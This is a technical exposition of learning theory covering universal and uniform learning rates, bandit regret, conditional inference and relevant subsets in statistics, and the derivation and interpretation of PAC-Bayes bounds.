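In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues classify the rates that are possible when the bound may depend on the distribution. They call a class of classifiers universally learnable at rate R(n) if a single rule has expected error at most C·R(cn) for every realisable distribution P and every n, where the positive constants C and c may depend on P. A uniform bound would need the same C and c for every P. They argue that universal rates are closer to practice, because the data source usually stays fixed while the sample grows. In a uniform bound, the worst distribution may change with n, as p = 1/(n + 1) does above.

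*A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that every class of at least three classifiers has one of three best rates for expected error on realisable data: e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means that for any learning rule and any sequence tending to zero, there is a fixed realisable distribution on which the rule's expected error is at least of that sequence's order at infinitely many sample sizes.

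Finite classes have exponential rates, for much the same reason as in the rare-input problem. Let ε be the smallest positive error of any classifier in the class. A classifier with positive error fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. If a rule always outputs a classifier from the class that fits the data, its expected error is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n times the number of classifiers. This exponential bound is not uniform over P, because ε depends on P and can be arbitrarily small.

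For infinite classes, the rate depends on whether certain infinite trees exist. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input with a branch for each of its two possible labels, and the labels along any finite path from the root must agree with some classifier in the class. Thresholds on [0, 1] have an infinite Littlestone tree, because the inputs can start at 1/2 and keep halving the interval where the threshold may lie. Thresholds at positive integers do not, because once some integer has label 1, only finitely many thresholds remain possible.

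A class without an infinite Littlestone tree has an exponential rate. A VCL tree is like a Littlestone tree, but each node holds a set of inputs, with larger sets at greater depths, and has a branch for every possible labelling of its set. If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, its best rate is 1/n. If it has an infinite VCL tree, its rate is arbitrarily slow.

The last two columns of this table show that the uniform and universal rates do little to determine each other. In the "one block" class, the inputs are divided into blocks of size 1, 2, 3, …, and each classifier outputs 1 on some subset of a single block and 0 everywhere else.

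| Class | VC dimension | Best uniform rate | Best universal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at positive integers | 1 | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Subsets of one block | infinite | none | e^(−n) |
| All measurable functions on the real line | infinite | none | arbitrarily slow |

For the one-block class, one rule predicts 1 only on inputs that appeared in the sample with label 1. Its error is the sum of p(x)(1 − p(x))^n over the inputs x whose true label is 1, where p(x) is the frequency of x. This sum has finitely many terms, so it falls exponentially in n for every fixed distribution. But if the relevant block has 2n equally frequent inputs, all labelled 1, the error is (1 − 1/(2n))^n, or about 0.6.

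Other rules can't avoid this problem. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) gives a short proof that applies here. Suppose a block of 2n equally frequent inputs is labelled by fair coin tosses. The n training examples leave at least half of the inputs unseen, and any prediction on an unseen input is wrong with probability 1/2. The average error over labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so some fixed labelling gives an expected error at least this large. A larger n needs a larger block, so the proof does not produce one distribution that is hard for every n. By dominated convergence, the average error of the rule above tends to zero under every prior on this class, even though no uniform bound can be below 1/4 at any sample size.

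If Θ contains all distributions, some rules still converge at every one of them. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, give as an example a histogram rule with suitably chosen cell sizes, whose expected error tends to L*(θ), the smallest error achievable by someone who knows θ. But they show that no rule converges at a specified rate for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a stronger result, in which one fixed distribution makes convergence as slow as one likes along a subsequence of sample sizes. For rules that converge at every distribution, dominated convergence shows that the average excess risk tends to zero under any prior, but a rate requires more information about the prior.

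Universal rates also depend on which distributions count as realisable. Antos and Lugosi consider classifiers that output 1 only on a finite set of real numbers, and find exponential rates when the true classifier must belong to this class. Bousquet and colleagues also allow distributions on which classifiers in the class can get arbitrarily close to zero error but not reach it. Infinitely many inputs can then have label 1, and by their tree criterion the rate becomes arbitrarily slow.

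### When a slow average implies a slow fixed distribution

The lower bounds in this theory come from averaging over a prior, so their proofs must show that the slow average comes from a single fixed distribution rather than a different one at each n. Antos and Lugosi show that it is enough for the ratio of the largest risk to the average risk, ignoring a set of parameter values with prior probability zero, not to tend to infinity. Some fixed θ then has risk above (1 − ε) times the average at infinitely many n, for every ε between 0 and 1. In the rare-input problem with a uniform prior, the ratio is about n/e, so the condition fails, as it must when every fixed p has an exponential rate.

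For thresholds with uniform inputs, the condition is applied only to errors on inputs with no training input between them and the threshold. The probability of such an error is at most 2/(n + 1) at any threshold, and its average under a uniform prior is at least 1/(2(n + 2)), so the ratio of the probability to its average stays bounded. So for every rule and every ε > 0, some fixed threshold has expected error above (1 − ε)/(2n) at infinitely many n. The midpoint rule's uniform bound of 1/(2(n + 1)) has the same leading term, so no other rule can have a faster rate at every threshold.

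### Noisy labels, and rules that achieve both rates

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption of realisability and measures error relative to the best classifier in the class. Finite classes still have exponential rates. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate but can't reach it. If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, its excess error falls faster than 1/√n, although no specific faster rate holds at every distribution. The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates. For comparison, the best uniform rate is 1/√n when the VC dimension is finite.

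*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies whether one rule can have both a fast rate at each fixed distribution and the best possible uniform bound. With M candidate predictors and squared loss, choosing the candidate with the lowest training error gives an exponential rate at every fixed distribution, but its worst-case excess risk is at least of order √(log M / n), whereas the best uniform rate is (log M)/n. Q-aggregation, which takes a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, achieves both goals. For some countably infinite classes, separate rules achieve the two goals, but no single rule achieves both.

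### Regret in bandit problems

A similar calculation arises in a bandit with two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ. (Bandit papers call Δ the "gap", but it is unrelated to the generalisation gap.) UCB1, a standard rule that picks the arm with the highest upper confidence limit on its mean reward, has regret at most of order (log n)/Δ over n rounds. Under a uniform prior on Δ between 0 and 1, the average of this bound is infinite, because the integral of 1/Δ diverges at zero.

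But regret can't exceed nΔ, since no round costs more than Δ on average. Leaving out constant factors, the capped bound is min(nΔ, (ln n)/Δ). The two expressions are equal at Δ* = √((ln n)/n), so the average is

∫₀^(Δ*) nΔ dΔ + ∫_(Δ*)^1 (ln n)/Δ dΔ = ½ ln n + ½ ln n · ln(n/ln n),

which is of order (log n)². At n = 1,000 it is about 21, compared with 14 at Δ = 0.5 and 83 at the worst value, Δ* ≈ 0.083.

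Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, prove upper bounds of order (log n)² on Bayesian regret that hold at every finite n. Most of the recent finite-time bounds before theirs were of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. Lai had proved upper and lower bounds of order (log n)² in 1987, in the limit of large n, so the extra logarithm isn't just a result of loose analysis.

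Their main setting has several arms whose mean rewards come from independent Gaussian priors of width σ₀, with Gaussian noise of width σ in each reward. The rule, BayesUCB, picks the arm with the highest upper confidence limit computed from the posterior. The proof begins with fixed arm means. While the confidence intervals hold, BayesUCB can pick an arm that is worse by Δ only if that arm's interval is wide enough to hide the difference. This limits the number of such picks to about

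8σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ² − σ²/σ₀²,

where δ is the failure probability used to set the intervals. Multiplying by Δ gives the regret from that arm. The proof replaces Δ by max(Δ, ε), which adds at most εn to the total regret, and integrates over the prior only at the end.

With ε = δ = 1/n, the main term is 8σ² ln n times the prior average of 1/max(Δ, 1/n), summed over the worse arms. This sum grows like log n if the prior has positive density where the best two arms are tied. The bound is then of order (log n)², although Atsidakou and colleagues describe it as order log n with a constant that depends on the differences between arms. With two arms, the coefficient of (log n)² is proportional to exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4σ₀²))/σ₀, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the prior means. It is small if the prior means are far apart relative to σ₀, or if σ₀ is very large, because near-ties are then improbable.

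The same method gives a bound of order (log n)² for UCB1, which does not use the prior. This bound and the one for BayesUCB agree to leading order as n grows. But as σ₀ tends to zero, the BayesUCB bound stops growing with n, while the UCB1 bound remains logarithmic.

Earlier proofs, following Russo and Van Roy, average over the parameter much sooner. They condition on the rewards seen so far, which gives the best arm and the chosen arm the same distribution, and then sum the confidence interval widths to get a bound of order √n. This loses information about the size of Δ. In simulations with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, Atsidakou and colleagues found their logarithmic bounds much tighter than an earlier √n bound, but the √n bound can be smaller when the prior makes near-ties common.

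## Does the bound still hold once the data have been seen?

Every guarantee so far averages over training sets that the learner might have received. Once the learner has seen its own training set, the data may show that the average does not apply. Given a prior on θ, the learner can compute the probability that the bound has failed for that training set. A uniform bound limits this probability only on average over training sets.

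### Three probabilities of failure

Say that a bound fails when q(θ, S) > ε. Its probability of failure depends on what is random:

at fixed θ: Pr_θ[q(θ, S) > ε], where only S is random

joint: Pr_π[q(θ, S) > ε], where θ and S are both random

posterior: p(S) = Pr_π[q(θ, S) > ε | S], where only θ is random

If the failure probability is at most δ at every fixed θ, the joint failure probability over θ and S is also at most δ. This joint probability is the average over training sets of p(S), the probability of failure given S, so E_π[p(S)] ≤ δ. But for a particular training set, p(S) can be far above δ, even 1.

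With 60 examples, the rule that puts its threshold at b has an error, b − w, that exceeds 0.05 with probability below 0.05 for every w. If w has a uniform prior, then given the training set it is uniform between a and b. The posterior probability that the error exceeds 0.05 is therefore 0 if b − a ≤ 0.05 and 1 − 0.05/(b − a) otherwise. For example, it is 1/2 when b − a = 0.1. About 82 per cent of training sets give b − a ≤ 0.05, and for these the bound is certain to hold.

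Someone who hears only the number 0.05 learns nothing about the training set, so the joint probability is still the right one for them. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) similarly states that a frequentist 95 per cent set generally justifies 95 per cent belief only before one sees the data or the set, whereas a Bayesian set also justifies it afterwards.

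### What Markov's inequality still gives

Since p(S) is non-negative and has mean at most δ, Markov's inequality gives

Pr_π[p(S) ≥ c] ≤ δ/c for every c > 0.

Setting c = √δ shows that the posterior probability of failure exceeds √δ on at most a fraction √δ of training sets. With δ = 0.01, it exceeds 0.1 on at most 10 per cent of them. Setting c = 1/2 instead, with the same δ, shows that it reaches 1/2 on at most 2 per cent.

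No better limit holds in general, because p(S) could be 0.1 on exactly a tenth of training sets and 0 on the rest. In the case with 60 examples, the limit with δ = 0.05 allows a posterior failure probability above 0.22 on up to 22 per cent of training sets, while the true share is about 9 per cent.

These fractions weight training sets by the prior, with θ drawn from π and then S from P_θ. At a single θ, the fraction can be much larger if π gives that θ little weight. But a uniform bound gives the same limit under every prior, as long as the posterior and the weighting both use that prior.

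The argument also works for expected error and excess risk, but not directly for the generalisation gap. If the prior-averaged error is at most ε, the posterior expected error is below 10ε on at least 90% of training sets.

### Nine examples that leave a wide interval

With nine examples, the midpoint rule's expected error is at most 0.05 at every threshold. Once the data have been seen, its posterior expected error under a uniform prior is (b − a)/4, where a and b are the nearest inputs on either side of the threshold. If these are 0.3 and 0.7, the posterior expected error is 0.1, twice the 0.05 bound.

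The stretch from a to b consists of two of the n + 2 random pieces counted earlier, so the probability that it is longer than t is (1 − t)^n · (1 + nt). At n = 9 this gives:

| Width b − a | Posterior expected error | Share of training sets at least this wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.2% |

The average of (b − a)/4 over training sets is 0.0455, the Bayes risk found earlier. So the uniform bound is correct on average, but the posterior expected error exceeds it on 38 per cent of training sets.

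The problem with a wide interval doesn't depend on the prior. Among training sets that leave a width of 0.4, the midpoint rule's expected error is exactly 0.1 for any fixed w between 0.4 and 0.6, because w's position within the interval is uniformly distributed. Nearer the ends, the expected error changes because the interval may stop at 0 or 1. It is lowest at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, where it is about 0.073, and rises to 0.2 at w = 0 and w = 1. The expected error therefore exceeds 0.05 at every w.

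### Two observations that bracket the parameter

Statisticians have long discussed a similar example. Two independent observations are uniformly distributed on the interval (θ − ½, θ + ½). Each falls below θ with probability ½, so they fall on opposite sides of θ with probability ½, whatever θ is. The interval between them is therefore a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ. But if they lie more than ½ apart, this interval must contain θ, because two observations on the same side of θ are always less than ½ apart.

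Let d be the distance between the two observations. Given d, the lower observation is uniform on a stretch of length 1 − d. If d is at most ½, the pair brackets θ when the lower observation falls in a certain part of that stretch, which has length d. The coverage given d is therefore d/(1 − d) for d ≤ ½ and 1 for larger d. A quarter of samples have d > ½, and the other three quarters have an average coverage of ⅓, so the overall coverage is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · ⅓ = ½.

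*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) retells this as a search for the hatch in the middle of a ten-metre submarine, which releases two bubbles at random points along its length. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them contains the hatch only about 5 per cent of the time. Another 50 per cent interval, the one that is best at excluding false positions, has the same defect. It is [1, 1.5] both when the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5, which leaves the hatch's position very uncertain, and when they are at −3.5 and 6, which almost determines it.

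Morey and colleagues use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for treating a procedure's coverage as the probability that one observed interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found such misreadings in every population studied, including people with long experience.

### Relevant subsets

Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned such examples into a general test. Suppose a procedure's intervals cover θ with probability γ at every θ, and let C be a set of possible samples. Then C is a relevant subset if, for some c > 0 that does not depend on θ,

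Pr_θ[the interval covers θ | S is in C] ≤ γ − c for every θ,

or if this conditional coverage is at least γ + c for every θ. If it is always below γ, or always above γ, but by a margin that may shrink to zero, C is only semi-relevant.

*Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) explains the definition through Buehler's betting game. Peter announces 95 per cent intervals and offers odds of 19 to 1 on each. Paula sees the same data and decides when to bet against him. If some relevant subset has coverage below 95 per cent, she can bet only when the sample falls in that subset and profit in the long run, whatever θ is.

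Cousins applies this to a problem from particle physics, in which a quantity μ can't be negative but its measurement x has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The standard 95 per cent upper limit on μ is x + 1.64. If x is below −1.64, the limit is negative, so it must be wrong. Whatever the value of μ, the limit is below μ in at least 10 per cent of samples with x < 0.

Buehler's definition concerns intervals, but Robinson (1979) extended such definitions to point estimates in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures*, so they can also apply to bounds on error. In the threshold problem, training sets with a width near 0.4 form a relevant subset in this wider sense.

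Paula has no such opportunity when the probabilities are posterior probabilities from a prior with total mass 1, as Casella reports in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, reviewing work by Pierce and Robinson. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every interval has posterior probability γ of containing θ, but the coverage within C is below γ at every θ. Averaging the coverage over θ makes the joint probability of coverage, given that S is in C, less than γ, but averaging the posterior probabilities over the samples in C makes it exactly γ. Both can't be true if C has positive probability under the prior.

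An interval can be reasonable even if it has a relevant subset. Student's t interval, the usual interval for a normal mean with unknown variance, has a relevant subset on which its coverage is above the stated level, but Robinson (1976) proved that it has none on which its coverage is below that level. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, consider the t interval reasonable given the data, and conclude that relevant subsets mainly show that conditioning needs careful thought.

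### The conditionality argument

Berger and Wolpert argue that a figure computed before the experiment is a poor one to report once the data show it to be misleading. In their simplest example, each of two observations is θ − 1 or θ + 1 with equal probability. If the observations differ, θ must be their midpoint. If they agree, guessing one less than their common value is right half the time. This procedure is right 75 per cent of the time at every θ, but once the data have been seen, the relevant figure is 100 per cent if the observations differ and 50 per cent if they agree.

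They then imagine a coin toss that decides which of two laboratories will analyse a substance. It seems obvious that the conclusion should not depend on what the unused laboratory might have found. In a learning problem, the coin might decide whether the learner gets 9 examples or 99. The midpoint rule's uniform bound is 0.05 with 9 examples and 0.005 with 99, which averages to 0.0275. A learner with 9 examples would quote 0.05 rather than the average. Bounds for a fixed n already condition on the sample size in this way.

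The argument leads to the likelihood principle, which many frequentists don't want to accept. Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from the assumptions that experiments not performed are irrelevant and that a sufficient statistic summarises the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, and under the principle it contains all the experiment's evidence about θ. Coverage and frequentist risk also depend on samples that did not occur, so under the principle they can't measure that evidence. In the threshold problem, the likelihood is constant between a and b and zero elsewhere. If b − a is 0.4, the fact that nine inputs usually leave a narrower interval doesn't change the evidence.

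Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over the probability of error. *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to keep a form of conditioning without losing that control. It concerns ancillary statistics, which are functions of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ, such as the coin toss or the distance d. The paper argues that most of them are not eligible for conditioning.

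### Frequentist replies

Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, did not claim that they give probabilities once the data have been seen. As Morey and colleagues recount, Neyman's researcher decides to act as if θ is in the interval, and the justification is how often such decisions are right, even if each concerns a different θ. If a learner uses a bound on thousands of unrelated problems and it fails with probability at most δ in each, the long-run share of failures will be at most δ, with no assumption about how the values of θ arise. A posterior probability does not give this assurance if the prior is wrong. However, the assurance applies to all the problems together, not to a group picked out by the data, such as the problems with unusually wide intervals.

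In a passage quoted in *Error and Inference* (2011), Mayo and Cox argue that error rates matter to the case at hand because of what we can learn from them about the source of the data, not because of long-run performance. This answers the complaint that frequentists care only about repetition, but it doesn't settle which error rate to use when two are available, as in the submarine example.

In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) argues that frequentists can give probabilities after seeing the data. On this view, 95 per cent and "either 0 or 1" are both correct probabilities that an observed interval covers θ, and differ only in how much they condition on. Lee compares the interval to a positive flu test, after which a doctor would quote an 81 per cent chance of flu. But that figure uses a prior, the assumption that 10 per cent of patients have flu,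 and a confidence interval comes with no prior. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) treats confidence as a forecast of whether the interval covers θ. If the coverage given some statistic is the same at every θ, that coverage is the best forecast that uses only the statistic. For two uniform observations a distance d apart, the forecast given d would be d/(1 − d), capped at 1.

Kiefer developed this kind of conditioning into a general method. In *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, he wanted the stated confidence to reflect how clear-cut the outcome is while keeping a frequentist meaning. The statistician divides the possible samples into groups before seeing the data, then reports the coverage within the group containing the observed sample. Fixing the groups in advance prevents the statistician from conditioning only when the result is favourable.

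Berger and Wolpert object that the choice of groups is often arbitrary and sometimes impossible. In one of their examples, an observation can be 1, 2 or 3. Hypothesis P₀ gives these values probabilities 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, and P₁ gives them 0.0051, 0.9849 and 0.01. A test that rejects P₀ on 1 or 2 has error probability 0.01 under either hypothesis. But the value 1 is almost equally probable under both, so it provides hardly any evidence. Grouping the values doesn't solve this, because dividing three values into two groups leaves one value alone, and in that group the test is either always right or always wrong.

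The threshold problem has a similar difficulty. The positions of the inputs are a natural thing to condition on because their distribution doesn't depend on w, but w and the inputs together determine the labels and the error, so nothing random remains to average over. A frequentist must condition on less, for example on the width, and the answer then depends on w near the ends of the unit interval.

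Kiefer's other proposal lets the reported figure vary with the data, provided that its average is at least the expected error at every θ. For the midpoint rule, one might report an expected error of (b − a)/4. With nine examples, this meets the condition for w between about 0.06 and 0.94 but fails at w = 0, where the average report is 0.025 and the expected error is 0.05. Reporting (b − a)/2 always meets the condition, because the error can't exceed it on any training set. This bound needs no prior and still holds once the data have been seen, but it is twice the posterior expected error.

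### When the two readings agree

With two uniform observations a distance d apart, the possible values of θ form an interval of length 1 − d. The middle half of this interval has both a Bayesian and a frequentist guarantee. It has posterior probability 1/2 under a flat prior, and it covers θ half the time at every θ, even among samples with the same d. Morey and colleagues point out that it is worse at excluding false values than the improved version of the bracketing procedure, so someone choosing by that criterion alone would reject it.

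A prior is a matching prior if its credible sets (sets with a stated posterior probability) cover θ with that same probability at every θ. The flat prior in this example has infinite mass, but some problems have matching priors with total mass 1. *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) cites a proof that such priors exist in problems with a compact parameter space, such as a closed and bounded interval. *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (2020) defines matching for a chosen family of credible sets, so a prior that matches for one family need not match for another.

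On unbounded parameter spaces, a prior with total mass 1 may have to favour some region over others. For example, let x be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and give θ a standard normal prior. The 95 per cent credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39. It contains θ 99.4 per cent of the time when θ = 0, but only 11 per cent of the time when θ = 4.

In large samples, credible and confidence intervals usually agree without a special prior. In a regular model, where the likelihood is smooth and the number of parameters is fixed, the posterior is approximately normal and centred near the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a spread that matches that estimate's sampling error. The intervals then nearly coincide for any prior with a smooth, positive density around the true θ.

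For one-sided intervals, the difference between coverage and posterior probability is usually of order 1/√n. *Objective Priors* (2011) explains why Jeffreys' prior reduces this to order 1/n in problems with one parameter. Jeffreys' prior is flat once θ is rescaled so that the data are equally informative at every value. On that scale, the problem resembles estimating a normal mean with known variance, where a flat prior makes coverage and posterior probability equal.

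*Coherent frequentism* (2009) argues on pragmatic grounds for using confidence levels computed before the data are seen, as an approximation to the confidence one would have afterwards. The approximation is good for large samples in regular problems, but the threshold problem is not regular, because its likelihood drops abruptly to zero at a and b. The posterior therefore stays flat and never approaches a normal curve. More data shrink both the uniform bound 1/(2(n + 1)) and the posterior expected error (b − a)/4, but their ratio keeps varying between training sets. As n grows, the share of training sets on which the posterior expected error exceeds the uniform bound tends to 3e^(−2), or about 41 per cent. The share on which it is more than twice the bound tends to 5e^(−4), or about 9 per cent.

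## Is a guarantee Bayesian because the method uses a prior?

A guarantee is Bayesian if it averages the learner's error over a prior π, whether or not the learner uses a prior to make its predictions. For example, the midpoint rule is the best rule under a uniform prior on the threshold, but its uniform bound needs no prior, and someone could have proposed the rule without considering priors.

### The four combinations

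The standard guarantee for a learner without a prior applies when the learner picks the predictor with the lowest training error from a set of M. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a given predictor's training error is misleading, and summing this bound over all M predictors (the "union bound") covers whichever one the learner picks. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, the chosen predictor's population error exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ, whatever the data distribution.

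An average over a prior can also apply to either a Bayesian or a frequentist learner. Ebtekar and colleagues compare one of each, both trying to predict an unknown function. The Bayesian learner starts from a uniform prior over all functions, and the frequentist learner draws a function at random from those that agree with the data. In the modulo-19 example, any prediction on an unseen input has an average error of 18/19 under that prior, so both learners have the same average error.

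| | Holds for every data distribution | Averaged over a prior on data distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses no prior | Lowest training error among M predictors: gap at most √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ | Random function that fits the data: error 18/19 on unseen inputs |
| Learner uses a prior | Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound | Bayesian prediction from a uniform prior over functions: error 18/19 on unseen inputs |

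The (log n)² bound on UCB1's average regret belongs in the top right cell, since UCB1 ignores the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds cause the most confusion, because they have "Bayes" in their name and a "prior" in their formula but hold for every data distribution.

### Catoni's bound, step by step

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that randomises. After seeing the training set S, it chooses a distribution Q over predictors, the PAC-Bayes posterior, and draws a predictor from it. Write L(Q, θ) and L̂(Q, S) for the population and training errors averaged over that draw. The PAC-Bayes prior Q₀ is another distribution over predictors, fixed before anyone sees S. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

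KL(Q‖Q₀) = E_{h∼Q}[ln(Q(h)/Q₀(h))]

measures how far Q has moved from Q₀. It is zero when the two are equal, and infinite if Q gives weight to predictors that Q₀ excludes.

Olivier Catoni's bound, in the form that Alquier gives, covers losses between 0 and C. Fix a number β > 0 and a failure probability δ. Then for every θ, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets from P_θ, all distributions Q satisfy

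L(Q, θ) ≤ L̂(Q, S) + βC²/(8n) + [KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ)]/β.

A larger β reduces the last term and increases the one before it. The choice of β can't depend on S, although *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves a version that holds for all β at once, with an extra term that grows only logarithmically with n.

To prove the bound, start with a single predictor h chosen without looking at the data. At fixed θ its n losses are independent, and the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

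E_θ[e^(β(L(h,θ) − L̂(h,S)))] ≤ e^(β²C²/(8n)).

The right-hand side is the same for every h, so it also bounds the average over h drawn from Q₀. Since Q₀ does not depend on S, the order of the two averages doesn't matter. The quantity

Z(S) = E_{h∼Q₀}[e^(β(L(h,θ) − L̂(h,S)))]

therefore has mean at most e^(β²C²/(8n)) over training sets. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times that value with probability at most δ.

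The remaining step is a change of measure from Q₀ to Q. For any function f of the predictor,

E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln E_{h∼Q₀}[e^(f(h))].

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of e^f under Q₀ equals the average of e^f · Q₀/Q under Q, and moving the logarithm inside that average cannot increase the result. With f = β(L − L̂), the last term is ln Z(S). Replacing Z(S) by its upper limit and dividing by β gives Catoni's bound.

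The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explain why this replaces the union bound. The change of measure holds with certainty for all Q, so the proof applies Markov's inequality only to the single random quantity Z(S). The proof therefore still works with uncountably many predictors.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, give a small numerical case. There are two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. Let Q₀ give each probability 1/2, with C = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 100. If Q puts all its weight on the perfect predictor, then L̂(Q, S) = 0 and KL(Q‖Q₀) = ln 2, so the bound is

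0 + 100/4000 + (0.693 + 2.996)/100 ≈ 0.025 + 0.037 = 0.062.

The best β for this Q is about 121, which gives 0.061. That is exactly the union bound for M = 2.

### A bad PAC-Bayes prior makes the bound loose

The proof applies to an arbitrary fixed θ, so the bound holds at every θ. Its joint failure probability is therefore at most δ under any prior π on data distributions, and π need not be related to Q₀.

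In the threshold problem, let Q₀ be uniform over thresholds in [0, 1] and let Q be uniform between a and b, the nearest training inputs on either side of the true threshold. Every threshold in that interval fits the training set, so L̂(Q, S) = 0 and KL(Q‖Q₀) = ln(1/(b − a)). With 500 examples, a typical width is 0.004, and the bound is about 0.092 for β = 185 and δ = 0.05. If Q₀ instead has density 0.001 throughout that interval, the divergence rises by ln 1000 and the bound becomes 0.130. If Q₀ gives the interval no weight, the bound is infinite, but it still holds, as it does for the other two choices of Q₀.

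This Q is also the Bayesian posterior for w under a uniform prior, but the bound doesn't rely on w having that distribution. The bound isn't tight, even with the uniform Q₀. The true threshold lies between a and b, so the population error is at most 0.004, but Hoeffding's inequality allows for much more random variation than there is in the losses of predictors that almost never err.

A wrong π does more damage than a poor Q₀. The rule designed for only two possible thresholds had a tiny average error under its own prior but did badly at w = 0, so someone who relied on the average there would underestimate the error. A poor Q₀ only weakens the bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) states the general rule that "every valid prior yields a valid bound".

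The PAC-Bayes prior doesn't have to express ignorance about θ. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out that the theorem allows Q₀ to depend on the data distribution, for example by giving more weight to predictors with lower population error. The learner can't compute such a Q₀, but the proof only requires that Q₀ not depend on S.

A useful bound still requires a good Q₀. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest value a bound can reach depends only on the distribution of training error among predictors drawn from Q₀. With n, δ and β as in the two-predictor case, a bound of 0.1 requires Q₀ to put at least 1.1 per cent of its weight on predictors with training error below 0.1. For neural networks, researchers often get a good Q₀ by fitting it to part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the resulting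 guarantees are usually close to those obtained by training on that part and testing on the rest, which casts doubt on how much the PAC-Bayes guarantees explain.

### When the best PAC-Bayes posterior is a Bayesian one

For a given training set, the distribution that minimises Catoni's bound is the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to Q₀(h) · e^(−βL̂(h,S)). *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is an ordinary Bayesian posterior. If each predictor h gives the label y a probability p(y | x, h), and the loss is −ln p(y | x, h), then e^(−nL̂(h,S)) is the likelihood of the training labels. When β = n, the Gibbs posterior is therefore the normalised product of the prior and the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) treats Gibbs posteriors as a generalisation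 of Bayesian learning to other losses and other values of β.

Germain and colleagues also find that the smallest value of n · L̂(Q, S) + KL(Q‖Q₀) is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the labels under Q₀. Bayesians often choose the model with the highest marginal likelihood, and here that model also has the tightest bound. This justification for the choice requires independent examples but not a correct prior or model.

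This version requires a bounded logarithmic loss, so it gives zero prior weight to parameters that assign very small probabilities to labels. At β = n, the term βC²/(8n) stays at C²/8 as n grows, so the bound never approaches the training error. (Germain and colleagues use a looser constant and get C²/2.) With β = √n, the bound does approach the training error, but the minimiser raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n, so it no longer follows Bayes' rule.

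For classification, this is more than a defect of the proof. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a related rule that minimises

n · H(L̂(Q, S)) + τ · KL(Q‖Q₀),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, the divergence is in bits and L̂(Q, S) may not exceed 1/2. With τ = 1, the result is a Bayesian posterior for a model in which each label equals h(x) except for random errors at some rate, which the rule estimates from the same data. Suppose Q₀ gives a fixed positive weight to a predictor with population error p. Zhu and colleagues prove that for τ = 1 the worst possible limit of the rule's error, as n grows, is 1 − 2^(−H(p)). If p = 0.1, this is about 0.28.

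The rule overfits because some bad predictors fit the training data by luck. In the construction behind the result, the input is an endless list of binary coordinates, and predictor i outputs coordinate i. One coordinate disagrees with the label with probability p, and all the others do so with a larger probability q. Among the first (1 − q)^(−n) or so predictors, one will probably match all n training labels by chance. If the prior weights fall only slightly faster than 1/i, encoding this predictor takes about n · log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. Encoding the good predictor's training errors takes about n · H(p) bits. The rule therefore chooses the lucky predictor over the good one whenever q < 1 − 2^(−H(p)).

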